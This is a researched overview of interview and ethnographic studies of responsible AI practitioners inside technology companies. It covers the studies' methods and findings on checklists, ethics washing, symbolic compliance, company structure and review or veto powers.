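# Ethnographic and interview studies of responsible AI practitioners inside companies

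## What responsible AI staff do and how researchers study them

Responsible AI (RAI) is work inside an organisation to find, prevent or repair harms from its AI systems, such as bias, opacity or misuse. An RAI practitioner is anyone who does this work in a company, with or without an official role, including full-time ethics managers and engineers who test for bias alongside their main job. Since 2019 researchers, most of them at universities, have interviewed these practitioners and occasionally watched them work, to learn whether and how companies apply their published principles to the products they ship. The best-known studies are *Owning Ethics* (2019) by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) by Sanna Ali and colleagues.

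### The work

Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. Most of the postings fell into seven occupations.

| Occupation | Postings | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Study fairness, explainability, safety and privacy; develop fixes for the company's systems |
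| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Assess the impact of AI systems; translate between research, product, policy and legal teams |
| Data scientist | 10 | Build models and test them for fairness and transparency |
| Engineer | 8 | Build shared tools that check for bias and safety problems |
| Manager | 7 | Bring RAI practices into product development; launch ethics programmes |
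| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpret laws and policies for the company; give regulators feedback |
| Director | 4 | Set company-wide strategy; build up internal expertise |

In a product review, a responsible AI practitioner asks whom a proposed feature or sale could harm before the company commits to it. Microsoft runs such reviews for what it calls sensitive uses. They have led the company to turn down some customers' projects and put limits on others, according to *Aether Committee Microsoft*, an account on the website of its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The work can also include fairness tests, which check whether a system treats social groups systematically differently. In a simple version, a data scientist runs the model on cases with known answers and compares its error rates by sex or ethnicity. Practitioners also document how a team designed, trained and evaluated a system,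 often in a standard form such as a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. They train colleagues and turn laws or company principles into rules that a product team can follow.

Much of this work is persuasion. Managers told Rismani and Moon that they had to get people "on board with new ways of thinking and creating". Job postings for managers that named a field of study mainly named a technical one, but most of the five managers interviewed had degrees in subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy.

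RAI staff have no standard place on the organisation chart. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) draws on interviews with 25 AI practitioners at a large multinational technology company. Some belonged to "vertical" teams attached to one product, others to "horizontal" teams that gave advice or oversight across many. Microsoft combines the two in what it calls a hub-and-spoke model, with central bodies at the hub and responsibility spread through the company. At Salesforce, a business software firm, the first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, Paula Goldman, reported to the Chief Equality Officer. Her speaker biography on the UN Global Compact site, *Paula Goldman*, now also lists her as an executive vice-president of product.

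### Why companies created the roles

Organisations had responsibility practices long before AI (Ruster, 2025, *Responsible AI Practices*). Jobs and committees devoted to AI came later. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, takes 2018 as the year most technology companies became active in the area. The dates at individual firms roughly fit. Microsoft documents give both 2016 and 2017 as the start of its Aether Committee, which advises senior leaders on AI. Microsoft adopted AI principles in 2018 and created an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Salesforce announced Goldman's appointment in December 2018.

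Rismani and Moon attribute the new roles to growing regulation and growing press coverage of the harms of AI. Salesforce had faced such coverage before it hired Paula Goldman. The trade outlet MediaPost reported the hire in *Salesforce Hires Paula Goldman As Chief Ethical Officer* and noted that the company's contract with the US border agency had brought "an outpouring of criticism". That timing helps to explain why outsiders were suspicious of such appointments, though it does not prove that the criticism led Salesforce to create the job.

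They suspect ethics washing, which means displaying concern for ethics to protect a reputation without changing products. Deng and colleagues cite studies of organisations that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others in which practitioners feared that their work was turning into box-ticking. They also point to a precedent in employment law. After the United States banned discrimination at work, employers set up compliance procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, even where practices had not changed.

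Outsiders can't easily tell whether the charge is fair in a given case, because a company whose ethics office has power and one whose office is for show can publish the same principles and press releases. Only insiders see what happens when a reviewer objects to a launch, which is where the two companies differ. A committed practitioner can also work for a company that wants only the appearance of commitment, so researchers have to ask about decisions as well as beliefs.

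### How the studies work

No public register of responsible AI practitioners exists, so researchers cannot draw a random sample. Rismani and Moon used referrals from their professional network, searched for relevant job titles, and looked for industry authors at two academic conferences on AI ethics. They required candidates to have spent at least three months in the role. Many researchers add snowball sampling, in which each participant recommends others. Its main weakness is that people recommend friends who think as they do. To counter this, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

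Researchers also use semi-structured interviews, in which they ask a fixed list of questions but are free to follow up on the answers. This makes the interviews comparable while letting participants raise problems the researcher had not thought of. Rismani and Moon prepared ten questions and talked to each person for 45 to 60 minutes.

The researchers then transcribe the recordings and code them, which means giving passages short labels. If an engineer recalls that a launch date left no time for a bias test, the researcher might label the passage "time pressure", and later group that label with "no budget" and "too few staff" under the theme of scarce resources. Some teams start from a ready-made list of codes. Rismani and Moon, for example, used one drawn from the job postings. Field and colleagues instead developed their codes from the transcripts. The labels depend on judgement, so a second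 person often codes part of the material to check whether the labels match.

Interviews collect what people remember and choose to tell, while observation also captures things they do but would not think to mention. The fullest form of observation is ethnography, in which researchers observe people at length in their own setting. Passi and Barocas (2019) used this method in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and more than 400 pages of notes.

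Their main case concerns a DataVector subsidiary that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. A manager asked the data scientists to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team first defined a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would finance. Too few dealers shared their decisions to train a model, so the team redefined a good lead as anyone with a credit score above 500. Most applicants had some chance of reaching a dealer under the first definition, but people below 500 might never reach one under the second. The first definition, however, would have reproduced any biases the dealers already had. The staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of these choices, which they made while dealing with missing data, and they might well have told an interviewer that they had made no ethical decisions. The company eventually halted the project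 because the model did not work.

These were ordinary data scientists, not responsible AI (RAI) staff. Researchers tend to spend less time observing RAI work itself. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers spent about 22 hours in meetings at a technology organisation and interviewed five of its staff. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but saw in the meetings that practitioners were resisting the whole process, so they changed their research question.

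Some researchers already work at the company they study. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) reports on a small AI startup where Jarvers was both the AI Governance Officer and the investigator. He ran a workshop in which developers worked through the requirements of the EU AI Act. The developers welcomed the requirements that served users or their own work, but saw those meant for verification as box-ticking. Few outsiders could have arranged such a session. But Jarvers's job was to make the process he was studying succeed, so an outside researcher helped run the workshop and his co-author supervised the method.

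### What the methods can establish

Ethnographic and interview studies are good at showing that a problem exists and how it works. For example, one detailed account of a launch date cutting short a bias test is enough to show that this can happen, and how. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that they rated qualitative and mixed methods highly for explaining how harms come about, though few used them.

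Interview studies cannot show how common a problem is. If 20 of 25 participants report it, the figure describes only those 25, whom the researchers found through their contacts and who agreed to talk. Who agrees to talk also affects the results. Bo and colleagues warn that their 17 interviewees were probably already interested in the kind of research under discussion.

Interviews are also a poor guide to whether products improved. Finding that out would require comparing a system before and after a review, or similar systems with and without one. Interviewing the same people again gives better evidence of change than comparing two unrelated samples, but it still measures only their perceptions. For example, Deng and colleagues describe a study by Vaast that interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and found that they saw companies taking AI ethics more seriously.

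### Who speaks, and what gets published

Technology companies commonly have employees sign confidentiality agreements. The effect on research is hard to measure, because people who decline an interview for that reason do not appear in the data, and those who accept may speak only in general terms. Refusals are frequent. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of attacking language models to find their faults, includes three of the 16 people invited from industry.

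Practitioners who do speak to researchers have reason to fear being recognized, since few people hold these jobs and many of them know each other. Researchers respond by removing detail. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) describes employers, job titles, technologies and locations only in general terms. Rismani and Moon collected no demographic information, partly for the same reason, and Field and colleagues let participants review their quotations before publication. These measures protect participants, but readers usually cannot tell whether two studies describe the same company, or compare a participant's story with the public record of what that company did.

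About a fifth of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed had an author from industry. Researchers who work for a company or partner with it get access that others don't, but the company can set terms. Jarvers, for example, needed his chief technology officer's approval for the workshop and for the research on it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos list confidentiality and career considerations among the pressures on an insider.

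The review has such ties too. Five of its nine authors list Microsoft Research as their affiliation, and all nine had published studies that met its inclusion criteria. They know the field well, but they are also summarising their own work and, in part, their employer's industry. When they argue that long fieldwork inside companies is feasible, they cite the study by Passi and Barocas as an example, and Barocas is one of the nine.

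### The evidence as a whole

Deng and colleagues provide the most complete review of this research. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. They included only peer-reviewed papers that reported evidence gathered from people who work on AI in industry. This left 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, with two from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

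Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, with some overlap. Three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at their own work and questions them as they go, and two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore contains many accounts from practitioners but little direct observation and few tests of cause and effect. Combining the studies does not remove that limit. For instance, the reviewers report that more than 120 papers found practitioners short of expertise or training, but many of these papers recruited similar people in similar places, so the count does not show what share of companies have this problem.

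Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. Researchers have also focused more on machine-learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers than on the lawyers, executives and procurement staff who shape the same decisions.

The most serious gap is that most of the studies deal with predictive systems, such as models that score loan applicants, and few with generative AI, which produces text or images. Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the older findings apply to generative AI, and they call for research inside frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Field and colleagues' participants included seven people who worked at frontier companies and four who had previously worked at one, but all 11 were research scientists, and the interviews were about automating AI research, not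 responsible AI work.

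## "Owning Ethics" (2019): how industry beliefs shape the work of ethics staff

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd doubted that ethics staff can change a technology company while working from the same beliefs that led it into trouble. They thought companies turn ethics into the kind of task they already know how to do, and stop asking the harder questions too early.

### The study

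"Owning Ethics" draws on interviews with 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Fifteen were team leaders or senior staff whose job titles covered some responsibility for ethics. The other two were outspoken tech workers who supervised nobody. Most of the 17 had a background in computer science. The paper also uses documents and the authors' own fieldwork, which included meetings of ethics staff. It does not report how long the fieldwork lasted or how the authors chose the interviewees.

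In companies, to "own" a project is to be responsible for it across departments, making sure other teams do their part without doing all the work oneself. "Owning Ethics" calls an employee responsible for coordinating ethics across a company an "ethics owner". One ethics owner, at a firm that sells software to other businesses, had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out problematic customers. She also spent a fair amount of her paid time criticising her own industry.

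Metcalf and colleagues trace the role to a series of public crises, including the part the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica played in the 2016 US election, racial bias in facial recognition, and tools for the battlefield and for immigration enforcement. Nearly all the interviewees named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed.

Companies had not settled where the job belonged. An ethics owner might report to an executive focused inward, such as the chief technical officer, or to one who dealt more with the outside world, such as the chief executive or the chief lawyer. Legal, policy, research and content moderation teams all did work close to ethics, so ethics owners looked for gaps, things the company could do but was not yet doing. "Owning Ethics" describes this as a trap, because the company's existing structure determines which gaps are available.

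### Three beliefs and a checklist

An institutional logic is a shared belief that people in an industry use to decide what counts as sensible or successful. Metcalf and colleagues describe three in Silicon Valley and admit that they are hard to separate. To see how each one works, suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its engineers must complete a ten-item ethics checklist before every release. One item is to compare error rates by sex and ethnicity, and another is to give applicants a way to appeal.

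**Meritocracy** is the belief that people hold wealth and power because of their ability. In the technology industry, it includes the idea that people who succeed at building software are also fit to judge its effects on society. Some interviewees presented engineers as best placed to judge whether a feared harm was realistic, which left the engineers free to dismiss it. A checklist suits this belief because it leaves the judgement with engineers, and no job applicant or employment lawyer has to see the answers. If something goes wrong, the company can blame the engineer who ticked the box.

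**Technological solutionism** is the belief that social problems have technical solutions. A senior management consultant told the researchers that a company was "not going to have an issue with the AI" if it had good data, checked for fairness and corrected bias. Checklists fit this belief too, because they turn ethics into a procedure that can be completed. In a later talk with Metcalf, Moss objected that many of the most stubborn harms come from products that work exactly as intended, according to Stanford HAI's account, *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020). The ranking software might, for instance, correctly follow an employer's wish to reject anyone who has taken years off to care for a relative. Comparing error rates would not reveal a fault, because the software would be doing what the employer wanted.

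**Market fundamentalism** is the belief that a free market will recognise and reward the best ideas, so anyone who wants a costly safeguard has to justify it commercially. A senior research leader said that staff would ignore a process they saw as a pointless roadblock, "because they don't have to". An executive worried about falling behind by following rules that "don't even exist". A checklist is cheap and seldom delays a release, and small firms can copy one without paying to develop their own.

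### How the checklist can go wrong

"Owning Ethics" warns above all that a finished checklist gives an "illusion of completion". For example, a team building software to rank job applicants might tick ten boxes, and everyone would then treat the ethics as done, though nobody had asked whether software should rank applicants at all or whether to refuse a particular employer as a customer. After that, there is no obvious moment to ask.

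Metcalf and colleagues describe two further pitfalls. One is the normalising of ethical mishaps, an idea they take from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the Challenger shuttle disaster. Vaughan read the communications between NASA's engineers and managers before the launch. She found that they had followed their risk procedures responsibly, and that these procedures had allowed them to carry on despite repeated evidence that something was wrong. The applicant-ranking team could make the same mistake. Its first release wrongly rejects slightly more women than men, and the team records the gap and ships. The next release has a slightly larger gap, which looks small beside the last one, so the team completes every checklist and ships again. Metcalf and colleagues add that NASA at least had a clear list of intolerable outcomes, such as loss of life, while technology companies have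 no such formal boundary.

The other pitfall is "blinkered isomorphism". In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell used "isomorphism" for the way organisations in the same field come to resemble one another, partly through imitation. Technology companies' imitation is blinkered because they learn mostly from public scandals and rarely discuss the products they decided not to launch. If the ranking company wrote its list after a scandal over racial bias, competitors who borrow it will also test for racial bias, but their lists will leave out disability if the original does.

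Companies also gain from being seen to act. One engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

### How far the interviews support the argument

The interviewees said that outside pressure had created their jobs, that nobody knew where ethics belonged, and that ethics had to avoid hurting the bottom line. The authors infer that three shared beliefs explain these conditions and make procedures such as checklists likely to fail. "Owning Ethics" does not report how many interviewees expressed each belief or present a case in which a completed checklist led a team to miss a harm. Its comparison with NASA is an analogy, and it qualifies most of its claims about the pitfalls with "may" or "risk".

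Some interviewees did not share these beliefs. One engineer said the industry is not the meritocracy it claims to be. Others accepted that ethics has no "silver bullet", and ethics owners themselves doubted that routine software methods would be enough. Ethics owners may have to appeal to these beliefs when they need a colleague's help, even if they don't fully hold them. That would still support the paper's argument, which is about the procedures companies adopt rather than what people privately believe.

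A shortage of staff and time could also produce these checklists. Pilots and surgeons use checklists too, so the format alone is not evidence of Silicon Valley beliefs. Deng and colleagues link practitioners' fear of box-ticking to a lack of resources. A bigger ethics team would help if scarcity is the cause, but might only write longer checklists if the beliefs are. The 2019 interviews cannot separate these explanations, because a company that thinks ethics should cost nothing will also understaff it.

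Metcalf and colleagues see no reason to doubt that ethics owners want to do good work, but say it is too early to know whether that work will make companies more ethical. They also expect success to be hard to recognise from outside, because an ethics owner who fits in well gets more resources but objects less.

### Is a flawed checklist better than none?

In response to the critique, the interviewees admitted that their processes were partial, but as one put it, "at least it's something". This is a fair reply if the team would otherwise do nothing, but a weaker one if the checklist replaces a conversation they would have had.

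Participants in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), mostly current or former ethics workers, had mixed feelings about checklists but offered a more specific defence of them. They did not expect a checklist alone to make a team correct anything, but said it would bring in expert reviewers who could deepen the discussion. A few companies formally required product teams to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to review and approve any "sensitive use".

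This process addresses the worry about false completion well, because the checklist starts the review. An expert reviewing the ranking software may ask about applicants with career breaks even though no checklist item mentions them. But the company must employ such experts and let them delay a release, and only a small minority of participants described a process like this.

Companies' use of checklists has also changed. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in early studies rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work. By 2024, Madaio and others found data scientists and product managers rewriting the items to suit their own projects. This is some evidence that engineers don't just tick boxes without thought, though it doesn't show that the products improved.

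Moss and Metcalf themselves later defended procedure in *Too Big a Word*, a 2020 essay for Data & Society. It distinguishes four meanings of "ethics": moral justice, corporate values, legal risk, and compliance. Critics outside a company usually mean moral justice, which its staff are poorly equipped to deliver. The essay accepts that internal procedures can serve as ethics washing, but argues that critics are unlikely to get the justice they want without them, because procedures require everyone to take part and someone to decide.

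### The 2020 follow-up

Moss and Metcalf returned to the subject in *Ethics Owners* (2020), a longer report for Data & Society, a non-profit research institute. They kept the three logics, as Fancy explains in the summary *The Ethics Owners* (2021), and described six tensions in the job.

| Tension | What ethics owners face |
|---|---|
| Personal ethics and corporate duty | Their own convictions may differ from the company's |
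| Benefits and harms | They can argue for limiting a harm more easily than for adding a benefit to users |
| Business model | A practice that suits a consumer product may not suit one sold to other firms |
| Measurement | The industry's usual metrics often miss the effects of their work |
| Users and non-users | The company has data on its users but little on other people its products affect |
| Scale | Harms depend on context, while the industry is used to solutions that work everywhere |

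Moss illustrated the problem of non-users in an interview for Marketplace's *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*. A ride-hailing company knows how a change to its app affects its riders, but very little about people in the same neighbourhoods who depend on public transport. Teams often try to make up for this by meeting to imagine what could go wrong, but they struggle to imagine it for people whose lives are unlike their own. People who write checklists have the same difficulty.

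Moss and Metcalf conclude that ethics owners manage these tensions rather than resolve them. They recommend that ethics owners publish case studies, talk about failures, work with civil society groups and press for measures of social benefit. Case studies would directly counter blinkered isomorphism, since companies could learn from products that others had changed or dropped. Stanford HAI reports that some ethics owners were already exchanging cases semi-secretly at informal gatherings. Moss wanted regular meetings where employees could speak without first clearing their remarks with the press department. Confidentiality agreements hinder such exchanges, as they hinder interview research.

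### Selling responsible AI to the company

If market fundamentalism is as strong as Metcalf and colleagues believe, ethics staff should do best when they argue in commercial terms. Later research mostly bears this out. Deng and colleagues found four ways in which practitioners hoped to win support from their teams and leaders:

- making the work quicker and easier
- pointing to long-term profit and reputation
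- showing that customers want it
- citing present or future regulation

Many practitioners said that long-term benefits, such as customer trust and lower legal risk, were one of their main arguments to leadership. Customer demand could be more concrete evidence, and in two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once colleagues saw that customers were asking for it. Regulation was especially persuasive at companies that already had strong legal departments. It could influence companies before it was in force, because they hired staff and wrote policies in anticipation.

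But a commercial argument only covers harms that also hurt the company. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, or recently had. The interviewees could persuade product teams by invoking regulation or product quality, but had little to offer on questions that involved neither. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer call the result a "minimum viable ethics". At the company with the ranking software, an ethics owner could probably get the team to fix a gap between men and women, since discrimination law covers it. The same person would have a much harder time getting the team to reconsider whether to rank people by software at all.

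Deng and colleagues likewise warn that relying heavily on profit can reduce responsible AI to a branding exercise. They cite *Owning Ethics* among other works in support, so the warning is not wholly independent of the 2019 argument. But they also cite newer evidence, including a 2024 study of companies that followed ethical practices only when doing so suited their business incentives.

### When compliance becomes symbolic

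Deng and colleagues also see a danger in regulation, even though it might free ethics staff from having to make a business case. They call this danger symbolic compliance, where a company sets up the committees, documents and reviews that a regulator expects but goes on building products as before.

The main precedent is again US employment law. In *Working law*, Edelman argues that the law against discrimination is so broad and ambiguous that managers largely decide what it means in daily practice. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of her book, Dobbin recounts how personnel managers and diversity experts exaggerated the legal risk so that executives would pay for training and grievance procedures. Company lawyers then pointed to those procedures in court. Judges at first mentioned them occasionally and later treated them as relevant, and in two 1998 decisions the Supreme Court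 accepted grievance procedures as a defence in certain harassment cases. Employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them. Edelman supports this with years of court decisions, a survey of employers and interviews, a far broader base of evidence than in any study of responsible AI. Her account is also uncomfortable for practitioners who play up regulatory risk to win a budget, because the personnel managers did the same.

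Ahlawat and colleagues explain that Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, found a similar pattern in privacy. Companies limited contact between privacy staff and product teams, and produced extensive documentation that did little to protect consumers. Yet many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed saw privacy and security as examples to follow, because those fields had formal checks that AI ethics lacked. Their view is compatible with Waldman's, since he was asking what such checks achieved for the public.

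Deng and colleagues say only that the same pattern "may already be emerging" in responsible AI. They recommend that regulators ask for less exhaustive reporting and instead require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. The company with the ranking software would have to show what it changed after learning that the software was rejecting more women, not just report that it had compared error rates.

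## "Where Responsible AI Meets Reality" (2021): how company structure helps or blocks the work

Metcalf, Moss and boyd traced the weakness of corporate ethics work to beliefs in the technology industry. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, looked at company structure: who does the work, what earns an employee promotion, and who can stop a product. They found that companies mostly left these things unsettled, so employees who cared about responsible AI had to settle them alone. Such an employee might do responsible AI work on top of an ordinary job, design the procedures it needed, and persuade colleagues to follow them.

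### The interviews

The researchers conducted 26 semi-structured interviews in late 2019 with people from 19 organisations. Twenty-one interviewees were in the United States, two in the United Kingdom, and one each in Australia, Denmark and Japan. Six worked in product management, four each in engineering and policy, three each in law and machine-learning research, and two each in AI strategy, human resources, and marketing and sales. Ten had studied a social science and eight computer science.

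Rakova and colleagues found these people through their contacts and snowball sampling. They left out anyone who did only research, because they wanted people whose work directly affected a product. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers recorded 11 of them and took notes at the other 15, and several participants checked the notes to make sure nobody could identify them.

Fourteen of the 26 practitioners worked on their RAI projects alone. Eleven of the 26 were volunteers who did the work outside their official jobs. The other 15 had official roles. Their companies had hired eight of them from outside and moved seven from other posts, most often project management.

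In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be released. Some volunteers risked their careers. One interviewee said that many could not work out how to describe this work in their performance reviews, so they got no credit for it even though the company benefited.

### Four questions and three states

Rakova and colleagues sorted the interviewees' remarks into themes and arrived at four questions that any company has to answer. They described three states for each question. Prevalent practices are those the interviewees mentioned most, emerging practices are less common, and the aspirational future is what they described when asked about their ideal.

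| Question | Prevalent | Emerging | Aspirational |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do we act? | After pressure from the press or regulators | Before problems become public | Early enough to anticipate risks, using a company-wide system |
| How do we measure success? | By performance, with poorly informed trade-offs | With company-wide methods for evaluating RAI projects | By results that include the effect on society |
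| Which structures do we rely on? | None that hold anyone accountable | Support added to existing structures | RAI built into all product work |
| How do we resolve tensions? | Case by case, with conflicting incentives | Through rigid incentives that discourage action | In line with the company's mission and values |

Interviewees most often described companies that acted only after terrible publicity. Many said responsible AI could be a "taboo topic" at work, and one recalled running into the question "Whose job is this?" Some practitioners therefore raised the prospect of bad publicity themselves, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Another sent screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to influential colleagues. A few companies reviewed their systems before anything went wrong, with several teams sharing the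 work. In the ideal future interviewees described, software would test each model and pass the results to reviewers before release. One interviewee wondered whether to turn away customers who would not agree to an assessment in advance.

Most interviewees also struggled to show what their work achieved, because their companies usually judged them on revenue. A few employers had started to reward staff for teaching colleagues about RAI or for taking risks in the public interest. Interviewees wanted RAI goals to be among the key performance indicators by which companies judge product teams.

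Whether anyone acted on a concern depended heavily on who raised it. Several interviewees said colleagues listened to them because of their seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with an RAI team had seen ethical problems but struggled to convey them to managers, explaining that "more senior people are making the decisions". Some companies had created a formal route for taking concerns to management, or an internal review board. Most interviewees hoped for a rule requiring an RAI review before any new feature was released. One suggested a separate operations role to keep testing systems after release.

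The last question is about tensions, such as when reducing a harm conflicts with meeting a deadline. Most interviewees saw a mismatch among their own incentives, their team's, and the company's stated mission. They relied on their own values and personal relationships to deal with conflicts. One interviewee's team often built prototypes for a single region and had to step in to clarify that the prototypes were not meant for wider use. In the ideal future, leaders would turn the company's mission into goals for each employee and publicly admit failures.

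### An emerging practice that leads the wrong way

Rakova and colleagues say that one of the emerging practices takes companies further from the future their staff want. Under prevalent practices, employees settle conflicts personally. Some companies had shifted that burden to company-wide processes, but those processes kept the same incentives. Interviewees said that some employers rewarded engineers for complex technical solutions even where a simple one would do. Research and product teams found it hard to justify time on responsible AI because other projects did better on the company's existing measures.

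Suppose a data scientist at the company that sells applicant-ranking software discovers, two weeks before a release, that the software wrongly rejects more women than men. If the company has only prevalent practices, no one is assigned to work on fairness. The data scientist investigates in the evenings, looks for a senior colleague willing to listen, and perhaps warns that a newspaper could report the problem. The release may be delayed, but only if someone with the authority to delay it happens to care.

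Suppose the company has a review board, and the data scientist reports the problem there. The board asks the product team for a fix. The simplest fix is to stop penalising career breaks, but retesting would take a month. The team's bonuses depend on the release date, and its engineers win promotion for building sophisticated models, not for removing a variable, so they have a strong incentive to argue that the gap is small enough to accept. Even with the improved structure, the company may still ship the biased model, and it would now have a record that the board reviewed it.

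In the future that interviewees wanted, the team would have found the gap months earlier, because reducing it would be one of the team's targets. Engineers would get credit for a simple fix, and the software would need an RAI review before release. The company would also keep checking the software once employers were using it.

### The workshop and the veto

After the interviews, the researchers held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where they presented their early findings and divided the participants into 13 groups of four to six people. Each group received a description of an imaginary AI company with the prevalent practices and discussed how the company could change. Partnership on AI, the non-profit where two of the paper's four authors worked, says the exercise was based on the Two Loops model of change, in which a new system grows as an old one declines.

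The most radical of the four recommendations was a power to veto AI systems. Several groups said that a company should ask whether to build a system at all before asking how to make it fair, and that work must stop if the answer is no. They wanted people at many levels to have this power, including individual employees, internal committees, outside investors and board members, and they wanted a veto to stand regardless of other considerations.

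A veto would address the worry in *Owning Ethics* that a team finishes its checklist without asking whether software should rank job applicants at all. It would also settle the dispute between the review board and the product team. But Rakova and colleagues don't explain what would justify a veto, who would appoint the people holding it, or what would happen if one of them were mistaken. They suggest employees could exercise it through whistleblower protections, which shield a person who reports a problem but do not stop the product.

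The groups also recommended coordinating pressure from inside and outside the company, because employees know more about a system but outsiders can criticise it without risking their jobs. Rakova and colleagues point to research by Bamberger and Mulligan on corporate privacy, which found that vague laws could strengthen privacy staff because companies had to rely on their judgement. In Edelman's account of US employment law, however, vagueness let employers shape the standard to suit themselves. Both can be true because vague rules give power to whoever interprets them inside the company, so it matters a great deal whether that person can say no to a product team.

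The remaining recommendations were to open more channels between employees, leaders and the public, and to plan for how these measures depend on one another. One group proposed regular town-hall meetings where employees could comment on the company's values. Few would speak candidly without protection from retaliation, so a company that introduced the meetings before that protection might learn little from them.

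### What the framework rests on

The counts are the most reliable part of the study, because people know whether they work alone and whether responsible AI is in their job description. But they describe a convenience sample of 26 people, not the whole profession. The labels "prevalent" and "emerging" have the same limit, since they reflect how often these people mentioned a practice. For most practices, the paper gives no number, only phrases such as "a few" or "most commonly".

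The aspirational column lists what interviewees hoped for, since the interviewers asked for their "vision for the future state" of the work and what would have to change to reach it. Nobody tested whether companies with mandatory reviews or RAI targets release less harmful products. The workshop is not an independent check either, because its participants had chosen to attend an event on RAI and heard the findings before they began.

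The authors also worked in the field they were studying, at Partnership on AI, Spotify and Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on organisational change. This probably helped interviewees trust them with a sensitive subject. It may also have made it easier to conclude that companies should give RAI staff more money and authority, since both interviewers and interviewees stood to gain from that. An executive who had rejected advice from RAI staff might have described the same company quite differently.

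Rakova and colleagues do not present the three columns as stages that every company goes through. They draw on Debra Meyerson's idea of "tempered radicals", employees who change a company through small, persistent steps while keeping its trust. The framework is more useful for identifying where a company is stuck than for predicting how it will change.

### How much of that future has arrived

Much of what the paper listed as emerging has become more common since its interviews. Deng and colleagues find that early research mostly described individual advocates who improvised, while studies from 2023 onwards describe salaried responsible AI posts for engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts.

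Fairness testing has changed similarly. Many practitioners in the early studies had never done any, and some of those who found a bias did so by chance. Smith and others (2025) found specialists with dedicated testing procedures, and Voria and others (2024) found that some developers tested habitually, especially where their employers supported it. Several recent studies describe teams that look for possible bias while they are still defining the problem, the stage at which the DataVector team made its choices without debating the ethics.

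Companies have also begun to reward some of this work. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which good documentation had become part of some practitioners' performance targets. Such targets would have helped the volunteers of 2019, but they reward the people who write the reports, whereas Rakova's interviewees wanted targets for the product teams that would have to act on the reports.

Some of this apparent progress may come from changes in who takes part in the research. Once companies employ fairness specialists, researchers can interview them, and specialists will describe more organised work than volunteers did. A formal requirement is also weak evidence of progress by itself. Deng and colleagues found that in finance, human resources and healthcare, companies often made fairness testing compulsory but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

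A study that interviewed the same people again would avoid part of this problem. Vaast's *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (2025) may have done this, since Deng and colleagues say that the same 26 practitioners took part in 2020 and 2023. But Vaast's abstract gives 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Both accounts could be right if 26 people took part in both rounds, but comparing the full rounds would then partly mean comparing different people. Rakova's study also had 26 participants, but this is a coincidence, and Vaast's study is not a follow-up to it.

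Vaast writes mainly about moral ambivalence, the difficulty of choosing when there are reasonable arguments for opposite actions. For example, a developer might have to decide whether to release a slightly biased ranking tool that is still fairer than the recruiters it would replace. Such choices complicate the hope that companies could resolve tensions by following their mission and values, because two people who sincerely share those values could disagree about the release.

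The balance of power has changed less than job titles have. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often put RAI behind other AI development. RAI teams remain understaffed, partly because managers assign engineers to building models first, and startups find it harder than large companies to spare anyone. Some companies have set up steering committees or oversight boards. Hadley and others (2024) proposed boards that include outside experts and users, modeled on the committees that approve medical research, but such boards remain rare and often lack clear authority. Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses, which have led it to turn down some customers, come closer to the workshop's veto, though there is no evidence that their decisions are final.

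Deng and colleagues advise companies to define RAI roles, staff them properly, and give people a clear way to raise concerns and the authority to make decisions. Rakova's interviewees asked for much the same in 2019.

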